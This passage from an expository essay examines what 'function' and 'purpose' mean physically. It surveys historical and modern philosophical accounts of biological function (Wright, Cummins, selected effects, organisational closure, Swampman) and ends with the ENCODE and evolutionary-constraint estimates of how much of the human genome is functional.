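# What "purpose" and "function" mean physically, and why they are hard to define mathematically

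## What it would mean for purpose to be a physical fact

Teleology is explanation by what something is for, and also the study of such explanations. Examples are "the heart beats in order to move blood" and "pencils have a graphite core because they are for writing". People give such explanations in everyday life and in physiology textbooks, and treat most of them as true or false. They would say it is true that hearts are for pumping blood and false that hearts are for keeping the ribs apart. What, in physics and mathematics, makes such statements true? Physics describes where matter is, how it moves and what forces act on it. A complete physical description of a beating heart would include the position of every atom, but not what the heart is for.

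The physicist John Hopfield wrote that the word "function" "does not exist in physics", but that physicists who work on biology need to learn about it. *Emergence* (2025), a review of how new properties arise at larger scales, cites his remark and likewise says that quarks, atoms, fluids and crystals have no function, while a folded protein does, even though it consists only of atoms.

"Purpose" here covers both functions and goals. A function is what a part of a system is for. In a thermostat, an example from Matthew Tugby's *Teleology* (2024), the bimetallic strip has the function of gauging temperature. A goal is the outcome that a whole system's behaviour is directed at, such as a room at 20 degrees. Tugby argues that functions depend on goals, so that a part has a function when it contributes to a goal of the system around it. An object can still have a function without having a goal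 of its own. A hammer, for example, has a function in a carpenter's work but no goal, since it does nothing to correct a badly aimed blow.

### Three questions about one heart

William Harvey, the English physician who worked out the circulation of the blood, wrote in *On the Motion of the Heart and Blood* (1628) that the heart's chief function is to pump blood through the arteries. He was right about what the heart is for without knowing anything about how hearts evolved, since Charles Darwin didn't publish *On the Origin of Species* until 231 years later.

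His case separates three questions that people often confuse. The first is what somebody does in thought when they ascribe a function to a thing, or treat it as having one. The second is which physical facts, if any, make the ascription true. Those facts are the ascription's ground. The third is how the thing came to be the way it is.

An answer to one of these questions is easily mistaken for an answer to another. The claim that people see the heart as designed is about people, and it could be true even if the heart was not designed. Tugby notes that experimental philosophers have evidence that ordinary intuitions about the world are thoroughly teleological. The ease of ascribing a purpose is therefore weak evidence that it exists. Evolution is the answer to the historical question about the heart. Some philosophers argue that it is also the ground of the heart's purpose, and others reject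 this further claim.

Harvey's ignorance does not settle that dispute. A child can recognise sunburn by its look and feel without knowing what caused it, but a red patch is sunburn only if the sun caused it. An identical patch caused by a hot iron is not sunburn. "Function" may be like "sunburn", a word that applies partly because of history, or it may depend only on the present state of a thing, as "red" does.

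### The hammer and the doorstop

A hammer gets its function from people. A toolmaker shaped it for driving nails, and a carpenter uses it for that. This kind of purpose is derived, meaning that the hammer has it because of someone else's purposes. If the carpenter uses the hammer to hold a door open and leaves it there for years, it becomes a doorstop. Nothing inside the hammer has to change, so even a detailed description of the hammer alone can't determine whether its function is to drive nails or hold the door. The description has to include the door and the carpenter. It also isn't obvious that the hammer has lost its old function, because if its head works loose, it is a bad hammer even though it still works well as a doorstop.

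*An evolutionary approach to Function* (2013), a proposal for the formal catalogues of categories that biomedical researchers use, raises the similar puzzle of whether a spanner measured in inches loses its function when a country goes metric. Such catalogues try to separate a thing's function from a role that circumstances happen to give it, but according to the paper, this distinction is hard to understand and apply.

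Derived purpose can be traced to a person, such as the carpenter, but we then have to explain where that person's purposes come from. If they derive from something else's purposes, and those from something else's again, the chain either goes on forever or ends in something with original purpose, meaning purpose that doesn't derive from anything else's. The carpenter is one candidate for the end of the chain, and the heart may be another.

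### From Aristotle to Darwin

Plato thought that purpose in nature derived from a source outside it. In his *Timaeus*, a divine craftsman makes the universe and models living things on eternal Forms, so an animal's organs have purposes in the way a hammer does. Aristotle thought natural purpose was original and required no craftsman. His "final cause" is that for the sake of which a thing exists or happens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), he located both the goal of an organism's development and the principle that drives it inside the organism.

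In *Critique of Judgment* (1790), Immanuel Kant argued that human beings cannot explain organisms by mechanical principles alone, and that it is absurd to hope for another Newton who would explain "how even a mere blade of grass is produced". But he called the principle behind this a maxim of our judgment, and held that we cannot prove it from objective grounds. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *design and autonomy* interprets Kant as treating design purely as a heuristic for investigating organisms. His theory is therefore about how observers ascribe purpose, and he argues that we can get no further. This leaves open why people ascribe purpose to some objects and not others. Kant himself pointed to the way organisms regenerate and reproduce. Those are physical processes, and one can ask whether they, or something like them, are the basis for the difference.

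Darwin then gave an explanation of the kind Kant had ruled out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Darwin (1809–1882)* retraces his argument through three cases. A pigeon breeder has a new variety in mind and breeds from the birds that come closest to it. A farmer who merely shelters his best animals in a storm also breeds selectively, but without meaning to. In nature, selection happens without a goal or a selector, because organisms produce more offspring than can survive, the offspring vary, and some variations help their bearers survive and reproduce.

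Scholars still disagree about whether Darwin removed purpose from biology or explained it. The biologist Michael Ghiselin held that Darwin replaced teleology with a new way of thinking about adaptation. Lennox (1993), in *Darwin was a Teleologist*, argues the opposite, and Darwin's letters support this view. After the American botanist Asa Gray praised him in *Nature* for bringing teleology back to natural science, Darwin replied in a letter of 5 June 1874 (*To Asa Gray*), "What you say about teleology pleases me especially".

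Darwin explained a trait of primroses by its effect. Primroses come in two forms, which differ in the length of the style, the stalk of the flower's female organ. Pollen from either form works poorly on flowers of the same form, so distinct plants cross more often. Crossing yields more fertile and vigorous offspring, so selection would favour variations that promote it. Darwin concluded that the two forms exist to favour crossing, and he called this their final cause. Lennox argues that one can deny this is teleology only by assuming that teleology requires divine design or an inner vital force. The dispute is therefore partly about what "teleology" means. For physics, the important point is that the trait exists because of its effects in earlier primroses, so the explanation doesn't require the future to influence the past.

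### Explanation without equations

Biologists are still suspicious of purpose. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr listed four reasons, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats: teleological notions seem to assume a special life force, to let the future cause the present, to conflict with mechanistic explanation, and to attribute minds to things that have none. Other critics add that nobody can test teleological claims.

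Reductionist explanation, which explains a whole by its parts, has its own mathematics. A physicist writes down the laws for the parts and their starting positions, and uses the equations to work out the behaviour of the whole. *Telic intuitions across the sciences* (mrcbarbier, 2022), a post by a theoretical ecologist who trained as a physicist, argues that no comparable mathematics exists for explaining a part by its place in a whole. It says that most sciences outside physics and chemistry explain things by their function, but that this is "almost always done qualitatively, verbally".

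He finds the closest thing to an exception in grammar. "Cat" is a noun whatever surrounds it, but it is a subject only in a sentence such as "Cat bites man". Linguists discover these functions by experiment. They delete or replace a word and ask native speakers whether the result is still grammatical. mrcbarbier says that even here, the people who built mathematics on grammar gradually returned to asking how small pieces combine into large ones. He sees the same shift in ecology, where researchers set out to explain species by their contribution to something larger and then name the larger thing "the carbon cycle". He compares this to calling vision "the photon cycle", a label that identifies something measurable but misses what is interesting about the process.

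Some mathematics does bear on purpose, including control theory, information theory and optimisation theory. But the engineer who writes the equations for a thermostat supplies the target temperature, and the economist who calculates a best choice supplies the objective, a rule that ranks outcomes or gives each a number. In both cases, somebody has decided what the goal is before the calculation begins.

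### States, probabilities and bits

A physical definition of purpose has to be stated in terms of a system's states and how they change. The state of a system is everything about it at one moment that matters for what it does next, and its state space is the set of all the states it could be in. The state of a frictionless pendulum is given by two numbers, its angle and its velocity, so its state space is a surface and each swing traces a curve on it. Describing the state of a heart takes far more numbers, but its beating also traces a path through a state space, and only some of the possible paths count as pumping blood.

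Often nobody knows the exact state. A probability distribution then assigns each state a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. For example, if you shake three fair coins on a tray, each of the eight possible arrangements of heads and tails has probability 1/8.

Bits measure how improbable an event is. An event with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, so each additional bit halves the probability. Three fair coins all landing heads has probability 1/8 and carries 3 bits, while ten all landing heads has probability 1/1024 and carries 10 bits. The number of bits depends on the probability distribution. If magnets hold all ten coins heads up, ten heads are certain and carry 0 bits.

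The parts of a heart are in a very improbable arrangement, but improbability alone doesn't give a thing a purpose. Any particular jumbled sequence of ten coin flips is exactly as improbable as ten heads in a row, and nobody suspects a purpose behind it. Some other property has to distinguish the improbable arrangements that matter, and one proposal is that they have short descriptions.

### Six tests for a definition

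Philosophers of biology commonly ask three things of a definition of function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them canonical, though not everyone accepts them and they are not strict conditions.

A definition of function should separate functions from side effects, including useful ones. Noses hold up glasses, but that is not what they are for. *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* (2024) gives the example of the heart, which pumps blood, makes sounds and jiggles the fluid in the sac around it. Doctors find the sounds useful. The pumping, the sounds and the jiggling are all effects of the same contractions, and the laws of motion give no special status to any of them.

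A physical definition of function should also allow for malfunction, in which a thing fails to do what it is for. A heart in cardiac arrest is malfunctioning because it is still for pumping, whereas a stone, which doesn't pump either, isn't failing at anything. This difference is hard to capture in physics because a stopped heart obeys physical laws as exactly as a beating one. If we define a thing's function by its present behaviour, the stopped heart has no function and so can't be malfunctioning.

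A function should also explain something, such as why the part is there. When a donkey curls its upper lip, it exposes an organ that senses pheromones. Tugby points out that this contributes to survival, which helps explain why donkeys have such lips and organs. He also argues that explanations of this kind don't need causes in the future. A knife has the function of cutting even if it never cuts anything, and a cut that never happens cannot cause anything, so whatever grounds the knife's function must already be there.

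A formal definition must pass three more tests. One is that it must not apply to everything. If the bottom of a hill is the goal of a stone that rolls there, and an even spread is the goal of a gas that fills its container, then having a goal means little more than obeying physical law. Where the boundary falls is open to argument. Some authors ascribe functions to parts of the rock cycle, or to Bénard cells, the rolling patterns that form in a heated layer of fluid, and Tugby allows that the water cycle might well be goal-directed. The definition may include such cases as long as it excludes something.

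The definition must also distinguish a part's function from its other effects. The heart pumps blood, which delivers oxygen and keeps the animal alive. In a healthy animal all of this happens together, so observing healthy animals will not show which effect is the function. The function can also change over time. Feathers may have spread at first because they helped in mating displays, later because they kept animals warm, and later still because they helped them fly. Darwin, in a passage that Lennox quotes, compared such organs to a machine that a man builds for a new purpose out of old wheels, springs and pulleys. If a part has several functions, the definition should identify all of them and exclude the other effects.

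The last test is whether the definition can be checked against a physical description. Given the state space, the probabilities and the laws of motion, two people who disagree about whether a thing looks purposeful should still calculate the same answer. The hammer example suggests that describing the object alone may not be enough, and if function depends on history, the description must include the past. *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* raises a more radical objection. It argues that physics needs a state space that can be specified in advance, while evolution keeps finding new uses for old parts that nobody could have deduced, as when scales that regulated temperature in dinosaurs became flight feathers. The paper concludes that physics alone cannot explain the evolving biosphere. Even if that is true, it does not rule out a physical definition of function. The atoms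 in a scale have the same possible positions and velocities before and after it becomes a feather, and a definition can correctly classify a new use once it exists, even if nobody could have predicted it.

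## The heart: four accounts of what gives an organ its function

The heart's contractions pump blood and also make its valves snap shut, which produces the thump a doctor hears through a stethoscope. Let X be a part such as the heart, Z one of its effects, and S the system that contains X, such as an animal. A definition of function has to explain why Z is a function of X when Z is pumping but not when Z is thumping.

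In an early account from 1959, the philosopher of science Carl Hempel proposed that the heartbeat has the function of circulating blood because circulation brings nutrients and removes waste, both of which an organism needs for its "proper working". The heartbeat also makes noise, but that is not its function because the noise does not contribute to proper working. Cummins (1975) objected in *Functional Analysis* that this definition is circular, because being in proper working order just means being able to perform one's functions properly.

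Hempel also wanted the function to explain why the heart is there, but he saw that the heart's presence does not follow logically from its function. If an animal needs circulation, it must contain something that circulates blood, though that could be an artificial pump. Ernest Nagel, another philosopher of science, tried to repair the argument by requiring that the part be necessary for the effect. Cummins objects that his left kidney has the function of removing waste from his blood, even though he could live without it with a healthy right kidney.

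### Wright: the part is there because of what it does

Larry Wright dropped the talk of necessity in a 1973 article. His definition has two conditions. The function of X is Z if and only if

1. X is there because it does Z, and
2. Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, describe this as a causal loop, in which a part's effect helps explain why the part exists. Hearts are there because they pump, and the pumping results from their being there. The thump meets only the second condition, since it results from the heart but is not why animals have hearts. The definition also fits a hammer, which is in the toolbox because it drives nails. It doesn't mention evolution, so William Harvey could have accepted it. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits Wright's article with redirecting the debate, and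 says that much of the later work refined Wright's idea, even when its authors denied doing so.

Its breadth exposed it to counterexamples. In *Wright on functions* (1976), the philosopher Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist whose apparatus draws chlorine gas through a rubber hose. The scientist notices a leak in the hose, but before he can mend it he breathes the gas and falls unconscious. The leak releases gas, and it is still there because it releases gas, since otherwise he would have mended it. Both of Wright's conditions hold, so on his account the leak has the function of releasing gas, which is absurd. Another of Boorse's examples is a man who stays obese because his obesity stops him from exercising, though preventing exercise isn't the function of his obesity.

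A second difficulty concerns the word "because". An embryo's heart has to exist before it can pump, so its pumping can't have caused it to form. The pumping of earlier hearts could explain why later ones exist, but Millikan (*In Defense of Proper Functions*, 1989) says Wright denied that his "because" was shorthand for a claim about the past, and never explained how a present effect could account for why its own cause is there. Cummins complains that Wright's "because" needs analysis as much as "function" does.

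The three ways to remove the puzzle are to deny that a function explains why the part is there, to place the effect in the past, or to look for a loop within the life of a single organism.

### Cummins: a contribution to a capacity

Cummins denies that functions explain presence. What they explain, on his view, is how the containing system manages to do something. An assembly line can produce a car although no worker on it can, and we explain this by listing the simpler things that each worker can do and the order in which they do them. A worker's function on the line is whatever this explanation cites. In general, the function of X in S is Z, relative to an analysis A of S's capacity C, if and only if

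1. X is capable of doing Z in S, and
2. A correctly explains S's capacity C, in part by citing X's capacity to do Z.

On the causal-role account, pumping is the heart's function because the heart's ability to pump helps explain the circulatory system's capacity to carry food, oxygen and waste around the body. The heart's noise is not its function with respect to this capacity, because it plays no part in the explanation.

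But Cummins points out that the circulatory system as a whole also makes a throbbing sound of varying tempo, which the heart's beating explains. Taken literally, his definition implies that the heart has the function of making a rhythmic noise. He replies that such an analysis is hardly worth giving. A functional analysis is interesting to the extent that the parts' capacities are simpler than the capacity of the whole, that they differ from it in kind, and that the parts need a complex organisation to produce it. Explaining a sound by smaller sounds meets none of these conditions well. He concedes that this is a matter of degree, so on his account there is no sharp line between effects that are functions and effects that are not.

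Mathematically, causal-role function depends on three variables: the part, the system and the capacity. Once an analyst has fixed all three, an experimenter can damage the part and measure the effect on the capacity. The question "what is the heart for?" has no answer until the analyst chooses a capacity, and the analyst may choose badly or oddly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one can equally well analyse how a part contributes to disease or death. Mossio and colleagues object that even a hurricane seems to qualify, because small-scale movements of air and water together produce its large-scale pattern, yet nobody ascribes functions to its parts. Carl Craver, who defends an account of this kind, accepts that the right capacity depends on background assumptions that the theory doesn't supply.

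In 1987, John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter proposed that a part has a function if it gives its owner a propensity to survive, which makes survival the relevant capacity in every case. Cummins had already collected problem cases for this idea. Adrenalin speeds up metabolism and so helps overweight people lose harmful fat, but that is not a function of adrenalin. In some species of salmon, reproduction kills the animal, although the sex organs are working perfectly. Using the survival of the species instead solves the salmon case but creates a problem with pigeons. If flying became a waste of energy for pigeons because they had plenty of food and no predators, we would still say that their wings are for flying. The survival account could also make the heart's noise count as a function again, since heart sounds help doctors diagnose illness and so help patients survive.

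The most serious problem for Cummins's account is malfunction. His first condition implies that a heart that can't pump doesn't have the function of pumping. A heart with a hole in the wall between its chambers may circulate too little blood to keep its owner alive. On this account, the heart no longer has the function of circulating enough blood, so it hasn't failed at it. Cummins accepts this. The philosophers of biology Paul Davies and Arno Wouters support him and argue that biologists don't need a notion of malfunction when they ascribe functions. Their claim is more plausible for a zoologist working out how a jaw closes than for a cardiologist, who is interested in patients' hearts mainly because of what they fail to do.

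Millikan rejects the statistical account of malfunction, in which a heart is defective if it can't do what most hearts do. She argues that a thing's function can differ from what it typically does. For example, an animal's mating display is for attracting mates even if it usually fails to attract one.

### Selected effects: what earlier hearts did

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander put the loop into the past. Their version of function is selected-effect function, the effect for which past selection kept a trait. Put roughly, X has the function Z if and only if

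1. X descends by copying from earlier Xs,
2. those earlier Xs did Z, and
3. their doing Z helps to explain why the genes for X spread or persisted, and so why this X exists.

Wright's "because" now has an ordinary causal meaning. Earlier hearts pumped blood, the animals that had them left more offspring, and the offspring inherited the genes for building hearts. You have a heart because your ancestors' hearts pumped. Boorse's leak has no function on this account, because it isn't a copy of earlier leaks that spread by knocking out scientists.

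This doesn't yet exclude the noise, since every ancestral heart that pumped also thumped. A simple model shows what more is needed. Suppose that an animal's expected number of offspring is

*w = a + bP + cN*,

where *P* is the amount of blood its heart pumps and *N* is how loudly the heart beats. If stronger hearts are also louder, the animals with louder hearts will leave more offspring, even if loudness makes no difference to anything. Selection acts for pumping and not for noise if *b* is positive and *c* is zero. In that case a silent pump would have spread just as well, and a noisy bag that moved no blood would not have spread at all. The history that grounds a function is therefore a causal history. A mere record of which animals survived would not be enough, because it would show pumping and noise rising together.

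The main attraction of this account is that it explains malfunction. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping because it descends from hearts that pumped. Millikan argues that categories such as hearts, can openers and mating displays are defined by what their members are for, so some members can be defective. Resembling other members is neither sufficient nor necessary for belonging to such a category. A piece of driftwood may look just like an oar without being one, and a device built on a new principle may be a can opener even if it resembles no earlier can opener and doesn't work.

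Millikan adds that rival accounts tacitly rely on history. Someone who defines function by what a thing is disposed to do has to add "under normal conditions", because a mouse called Amos is disposed to run from cats, but not under water or without oxygen. Millikan concludes that normal conditions must be something like those in which running away helped earlier mice to survive. They can't be the average conditions in the universe, which is mostly cold and empty. They can't be the average conditions of mice either, because if somebody threw every mouse except Amos into space, exploding would count as normal behaviour for a mouse. And the conditions best for Amos's survival would include a world without cats.

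Davies doubts that selected-effect accounts allow for malfunction. If a heart is defined by its ability to do what hearts were selected for, then a thing that can't pump isn't a heart, and so it can't be a malfunctioning heart. In *Malfunction defended*, Sullivan-Bissett (2016) accepts that the objection calls for an adjustment. She adds a structural condition for belonging to a kind of trait, so that a stopped heart can count as a heart because of how it is built. This allows for malfunction, but it requires saying how much like a working heart a broken one must be, and Millikan had hoped to avoid questions of that sort.

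Cummins had raised a more basic objection. Whether an animal has a heart depends on the genes it inherits, and mutations arise regardless of whether they will be useful. Selection removes some genetic plans from the population but doesn't change the plans themselves. So, he argues, it can explain why animals with hearts are still around, but not why any of them has a heart. He is right about a single mutation, but a complex organ takes many, and selection affects where the later ones occur. If a crude pump helps animals reproduce, there are more animals in which a further mutation could improve the pump. Neander argued that selection is creative, whereas the philosopher Elliott Sober treated it as a filter on variations that arise independently. The dispute matters less if a function only has to explain why hearts are widespread.

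#### How much of the past counts

An ostrich's wings descend from wings that spread because they made flight possible. If all of that history counts equally, they are for flying, and every ostrich has defective wings. Peter Godfrey-Smith's "modern history" theory of 1994 avoids this by counting only recent selection, so that Z is the function of X if doing Z explains why selection has maintained X in the recent past. Feathers that first spread as ornaments can therefore be for flight now. Paul Griffiths likewise counts selection in the last evolutionarily significant period. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many critics remain unconvinced, and some complain that it is unclear when a trait gains or loses a function and that nobody can test such claims.

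Buller (1998), in *Etiological Theories of Function*, distinguishes a strong and a weak version of the historical account. The strong version requires selection, which only happens if some individuals have the trait and others have a different one. The weak version requires only that the trait helped the organism's ancestors survive and reproduce, and so contributed to its own inheritance. The difference matters for hearts because no vertebrate lineage has recently contained heartless animals that competed with the rest. A defender of the strong version can reply that selection keeps removing mutations that weaken the heart. But if no such mutations arose for a long time, the strong version combined with a recent-history rule would imply that hearts had lost their function, although nothing about them had changed.

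Things that first appear within one lifetime need separate treatment. For example, an immune system can make an antibody that no ancestor had, so there are no earlier copies of it. Millikan adds a clause to her definition that gives such a product a derived function, which comes from the function of the mechanism that made it. She also applies this clause to artefacts. Justin Garson, another philosopher of biology, instead broadens the idea of selection so that it can include processes that retain some items and not others within a single body.

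### The organisational account: the heart keeps the heart alive

A heart pumps blood to the muscles and the brain, and also to itself. Its own cells need oxygen, and they get it only if the blood keeps moving. Mossio and colleagues build their definition on loops of this kind. X has the function Z if and only if

1. by doing Z, X contributes to maintaining the organisation of S,
2. the organisation of S in turn produces or maintains X, and
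3. S maintains itself by means of different parts that make different contributions.

They call the mutual dependence in the first two conditions closure. The third condition, which they call differentiation, is meant to exclude simpler processes such as a candle flame, which keeps itself going by melting and vaporising the wax it burns but has no organs. The heart's thumping sound fails the first condition because it doesn't carry oxygen or do anything else that keeps the body in order.

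The account keeps Wright's loop but avoids his puzzle about "because". A heart's pumping doesn't explain how the heart first formed, but its pumping on Monday does explain why there is still a living heart on Tuesday. The account also answers the objection that the analyst chooses which capacity matters. The relevant capacity is the system's ability to maintain itself, which the parts depend on whether or not anyone is interested in it. Mossio and colleagues claim that their account unites the historical approach, which explains why a part exists, with Cummins's, which explains what the part contributes now.

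Malfunction is easier to explain in a weak heart than in a stopped one. A weak heart pumps less than the body needs, and that need is a standard that doesn't depend on an observer. A stopped heart no longer contributes to anything, so the present loop is broken. To say that it is still for pumping, we have to appeal to what it did a minute ago or to the kind of organ it is. The first option reintroduces some history, and the second requires a rule for sorting organs into kinds.

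Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez argued in 2016 that the organisational account reduces to the historical one. Their argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, starts from what parents give to their offspring, such as sperm. Sperm cells don't help to maintain the body that makes them. If they have a function at all, it is to help produce a new organism. To include them, defenders of the organisational account have to count parent and offspring as stages of one self-maintaining system that extends over generations. But then a male makes sperm today because his father's sperm helped produce him, so earlier instances explain later ones, as in Wright's account.

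The argument is convincing for reproductive organs. It applies less clearly to the heart, whose loop closes many times within one life. Even where the argument succeeds, it turns organisational function into something closer to Buller's weak version of selected-effect function, not the strong one, because a lineage could maintain itself in this way without any competition between variants.

Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, also criticises the approach, but for a different reason. He thinks it concentrates on how matter can realise an organism's original, or "intrinsic", purpose, and so takes too narrow a view of what teleological explanations say. He starts instead with the organism's goals. On his account, a function statement explains why something takes part in a goal-directed activity by showing how it contributes to the organism's goal. This agrees with Matthew Tugby's view that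 functions depend on goals, and it means we must explain what it is for a whole animal to have a goal before we can explain the heart's function.

### The swamp heart

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and the molecules there coming together, by coincidence, as an exact copy of a living human being, which he called Swampman. Swampman's heart pumps as well as a human heart. Does that heart have the function of pumping?

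On Cummins's account, the swamp heart has the function of pumping because it contributes to circulation exactly as the original heart does. Most versions of the organisational account agree, although a version that looks only at past contributions would give the heart this function only after it had beaten a few times. On a selected-effect account, the swamp heart lacks the function. It is not a copy of earlier hearts in the required sense, since its resemblance to them is an accident, and no ancestor's pumping helps to explain why it exists. Millikan discusses a double of this kind and accepts that its heart isn't for pumping, its eyes aren't for seeing, and its scratching of an itch has no purpose.

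The case proves that no formula, however complicated, can compute a heart's selected-effect function from its present state alone. Suppose some formula *F* could, and let *s* be a complete description of that state. The human heart and the swamp heart have the same *s*, so *F(s)* is the same for both. But the human heart has the function of pumping and the swamp heart has none, so *F* gives the wrong answer for at least one of them. The same argument applies if *s* describes the whole body, because the lightning copied the whole body.

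One could widen the description further to include fossils, relatives and other traces of the past. If the laws of physics are deterministic and can be run backwards, the exact state of the universe fixes its whole history, and a formula with that state as its input could in principle recover the function by first reconstructing the history. Selected-effect function belongs to the path that a lineage took through its state space, and two different paths can pass through the same state.

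Millikan defines a thing with a purpose as a thing with a certain kind of history. Her definition is theoretical, like the definition of water as H₂O. It doesn't describe what people have in mind when they use the word "purpose", so asking them about imaginary cases can't refute it. Many people find it obvious that two identical hearts must have the same function, but Millikan replies that this shows only how function looks to us. Fool's gold has deceived people who knew what the word "gold" meant, because what makes something gold is its atomic number, 79, and not its appearance. She answers the point about Harvey's ignorance of evolution in the same way, since people knew water long before they knew about hydrogen. Neander answers it differently. She thinks that it is legitimate to analyse a concept, but that the concept to analyse is the one present-day biologists use.

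Millikan also points out that nothing nearly as complex as Swampman has ever appeared without a history of selection. In the actual world, the right present structure is therefore an almost infallible sign of function. Anyone who accepts her account can still look for a formula over present states. Such a formula could reliably detect function without defining it, just as litmus paper detects acid without defining acidity.

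Ramana Kumar, a researcher in AI alignment, thinks an organ's function doesn't depend on its history at all. The swamp heart behaves as a pump in every respect, so he thinks it is a mistake to deny that it has a function. Matter that has a function is in a very improbable arrangement, and evolution explains how that arrangement came to exist. But on his view, evolution doesn't explain what about the arrangement gives it a function, and the swamp heart must have whatever that is.

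His view has the advantage that function could be calculated from a physical state. Its hardest case is a swamp heart that forms in cardiac arrest and never beats. If this heart is a broken pump rather than a lump of muscle, something in its present structure must make it one. Since the heart does nothing, that may be what it would do after a small repair, or what would best explain its valves and chambers, but then one has to say which repairs are small or which explanations are best. On the historical account, this problem doesn't arise, because the stopped swamp heart has no function and so isn't broken.

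The history that gives an organ its function can also begin at any time. Suppose that Swampman has a daughter. Her heart descends from his, and his heart's pumping kept him alive long enough to have her. On the weak version of the historical account, her heart is for pumping although her father's was not. On the strong version, hearts in her lineage acquire that function only once there are variations in the heart for selection to act on. Her heart and her father's could have the same structure and work in the same way. Whether it is absurd for such similar hearts to differ in function depends on whether function is determined by an organ's present structure or by its ancestry.

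### When the advantage depends on numbers

Selected-effect accounts depend on a fairly simple history in which a trait did Z, doing Z was an advantage, and the trait persisted as a result. In 2022 Joshua Christie and four colleagues argued that evolution often doesn't follow this pattern. One of their main examples is frequency-dependent selection, in which a trait helps or harms its owner depending on how common the trait is.

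Suppose an insect can be either green or brown, and its predators learn to look for whichever colour is more common. Suppose also that a green insect's expected number of offspring exceeds a brown one's by 0.2(1 − 2*p*), where *p* is the fraction of insects that are green. A green insect then has, on average, 0.1 more offspring than a brown one when a quarter of the insects are green, 0.1 fewer when three quarters are green, and the same number when half are green. The question of which effect gave green its advantage has no single answer for the whole history, and when half the insects are green there is no advantage to explain. Christie and colleagues also discuss traits that change the environment that selects them. They allow that selected effects may suit some simple cases, but they think complicated cases are so widespread that the simple ones are of little interest to philosophers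 who want a foundation for biological function.

Samir Okasha replied that the problem may be less serious if populations usually settle at a stable equilibrium. In the insect example, the halfway point is stable because if the green fraction falls to 0.4, being green is worth 0.04 extra offspring and the fraction rises again. Green persists because it hides insects from predators whenever it becomes the rarer colour, so we can call hiding them its function. The reply doesn't cover populations that cycle without settling.

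Garson replies that Christie and colleagues have mistaken what a function has to explain. People have asked what organs are for throughout two thousand years of debate about final causes, and answering them often requires citing a recent or partial contribution to fitness, even if the complete evolutionary story is more complicated. On this view, selected effects are easier to find but are only part of the explanation.

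This objection hardly affects the heart, because a vertebrate whose heart doesn't pump dies, however many other vertebrates have working hearts. It matters more for colours, courtship displays and other traits whose value depends on what the rest of the population is doing. Even a definition that fits the heart perfectly may therefore be wrong for much of biology.

### One word, two concepts

Many philosophers, including Godfrey-Smith in his 1993 article subtitled "Consensus Without Unity", have concluded that "function" covers two concepts and that biology needs both. Millikan, who defends selected effects, agrees that Cummins has described something real, but she uses different wording for each concept. Clouds *function as* producers of rain in the water cycle, but that doesn't make producing rain *the function of* clouds, because clouds have no purpose.

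Selected effects explain why vertebrates have hearts, which is a question about the past, while causal roles explain how a body works now, such as how oxygen reaches the toes. Sometimes researchers can find only one of these explanations. Ron Amundson and George Lauder point out that palaeontologists usually can't discover what selection acted on in an extinct animal, although they can work out from a fossil skeleton what its parts were able to do.

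Others still hope for a single concept. Philip Kitcher and Griffiths have proposed that both kinds of explanation ultimately explain the same thing, the fitness of the whole organism, while Mossio and colleagues propose the self-maintaining loop as the unifying concept. Either proposal would have to handle cases where the two concepts give different answers, such as the pigeons for which flying has become useless. Their wings still explain how they fly, even if flying no longer contributes to their fitness.

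Calculating a causal role requires a model of the present system and a capacity that somebody has specified, whereas calculating a selected effect requires a lineage, its variants and the causes of their success. Evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other. For example, a biologist can show that destroying a part changes what an organism does without showing that selection ever favoured the part for that effect.

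## The genome, a microprocessor and an attention head: finding a part's function by measurement

Biologists have no blueprint showing what a piece of DNA is for, and only indirect evidence of what selection favoured. They can measure what the piece does, see what changes when it is missing, or compare it with the matching DNA of other species. Between 2012 and 2014, two of these methods produced estimates of the functional share of the human genome that differed by a factor of ten.

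### Eighty per cent or eight

The human genome is a sequence of about three billion bases, the chemical letters of DNA, and less than 2% of them code for proteins. The ENCODE (Encyclopedia of DNA Elements) project set out to map everything functional in the genome, including the parts that don't code for proteins. In *An Integrated Encyclopedia of DNA Elements in the Human Genome*, the ENCODE Project Consortium (2012) counted a segment as functional if it encodes a defined product, such as a protein, or displays "a reproducible biochemical signature".

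The laboratories looked for several such signatures, including stretches of DNA that cells copy into RNA and short sequences where certain proteins bind and turn nearby genes up or down. They also looked for chemical marks on histones, the proteins that DNA winds around, and for places where the DNA is packed loosely enough for an enzyme called DNase I to cut it. The consortium combined 1,640 data sets from 147 cell types and calculated how much of the genome each kind of evidence covered.

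| Evidence | Share of the genome |
|---|---|
| Any of the biochemical events | 80.4% |
| Copying into RNA | 62% |
| Histone marks | 56.1% |
| Loosely packed DNA | 15.2% |
| Regions where the tested proteins bind | 8.1% |
| Only the short sequences that show direct contact with a protein | 8.5% |

The categories overlap, so the rows don't add up to the total. A base counts towards the 80.4% if it took part in at least one event in at least one type of cell. Most of that total comes from RNA and from histone marks that spread over long stretches of DNA, and without these two the figure falls to 44.2%. The strictest criterion, in the last row, gives a figure close to the estimates evolutionary biologists were getting by a different method.

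Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014) took that other approach in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, looking for the effects of purifying selection, which removes harmful mutations from a population. Mutations that insert or delete bases can persist in DNA that does nothing useful, but in DNA that matters to the organism, many of them harm their carriers and die out. Functional DNA should therefore contain unusually long stretches without insertions or deletions.

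Suppose each base has a 1 in 100 chance of showing an insertion or deletion when we line up the genomes of two species. If these changes fall at random, an intact stretch reaches at least *L* bases with probability 0.99^*L*, so about 1 in 150 reaches 500 bases. If the real genomes contain many more long stretches than this, we can use the excess to estimate the amount of DNA that selection has protected. Rands and colleagues' model also allows for differences in mutation rate between parts of the genome.

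A comparison of two species can only find DNA that selection has protected in both. By this method humans share about 69 million bases of protected DNA with mice, about 101 million with dogs and about 111 million with horses, and the amount falls as the evolutionary distance grows. Rands and colleagues explain the fall by turnover, in which some stretches lose their function while others acquire one. In their model, the protected DNA that two species at distance *d* still share is

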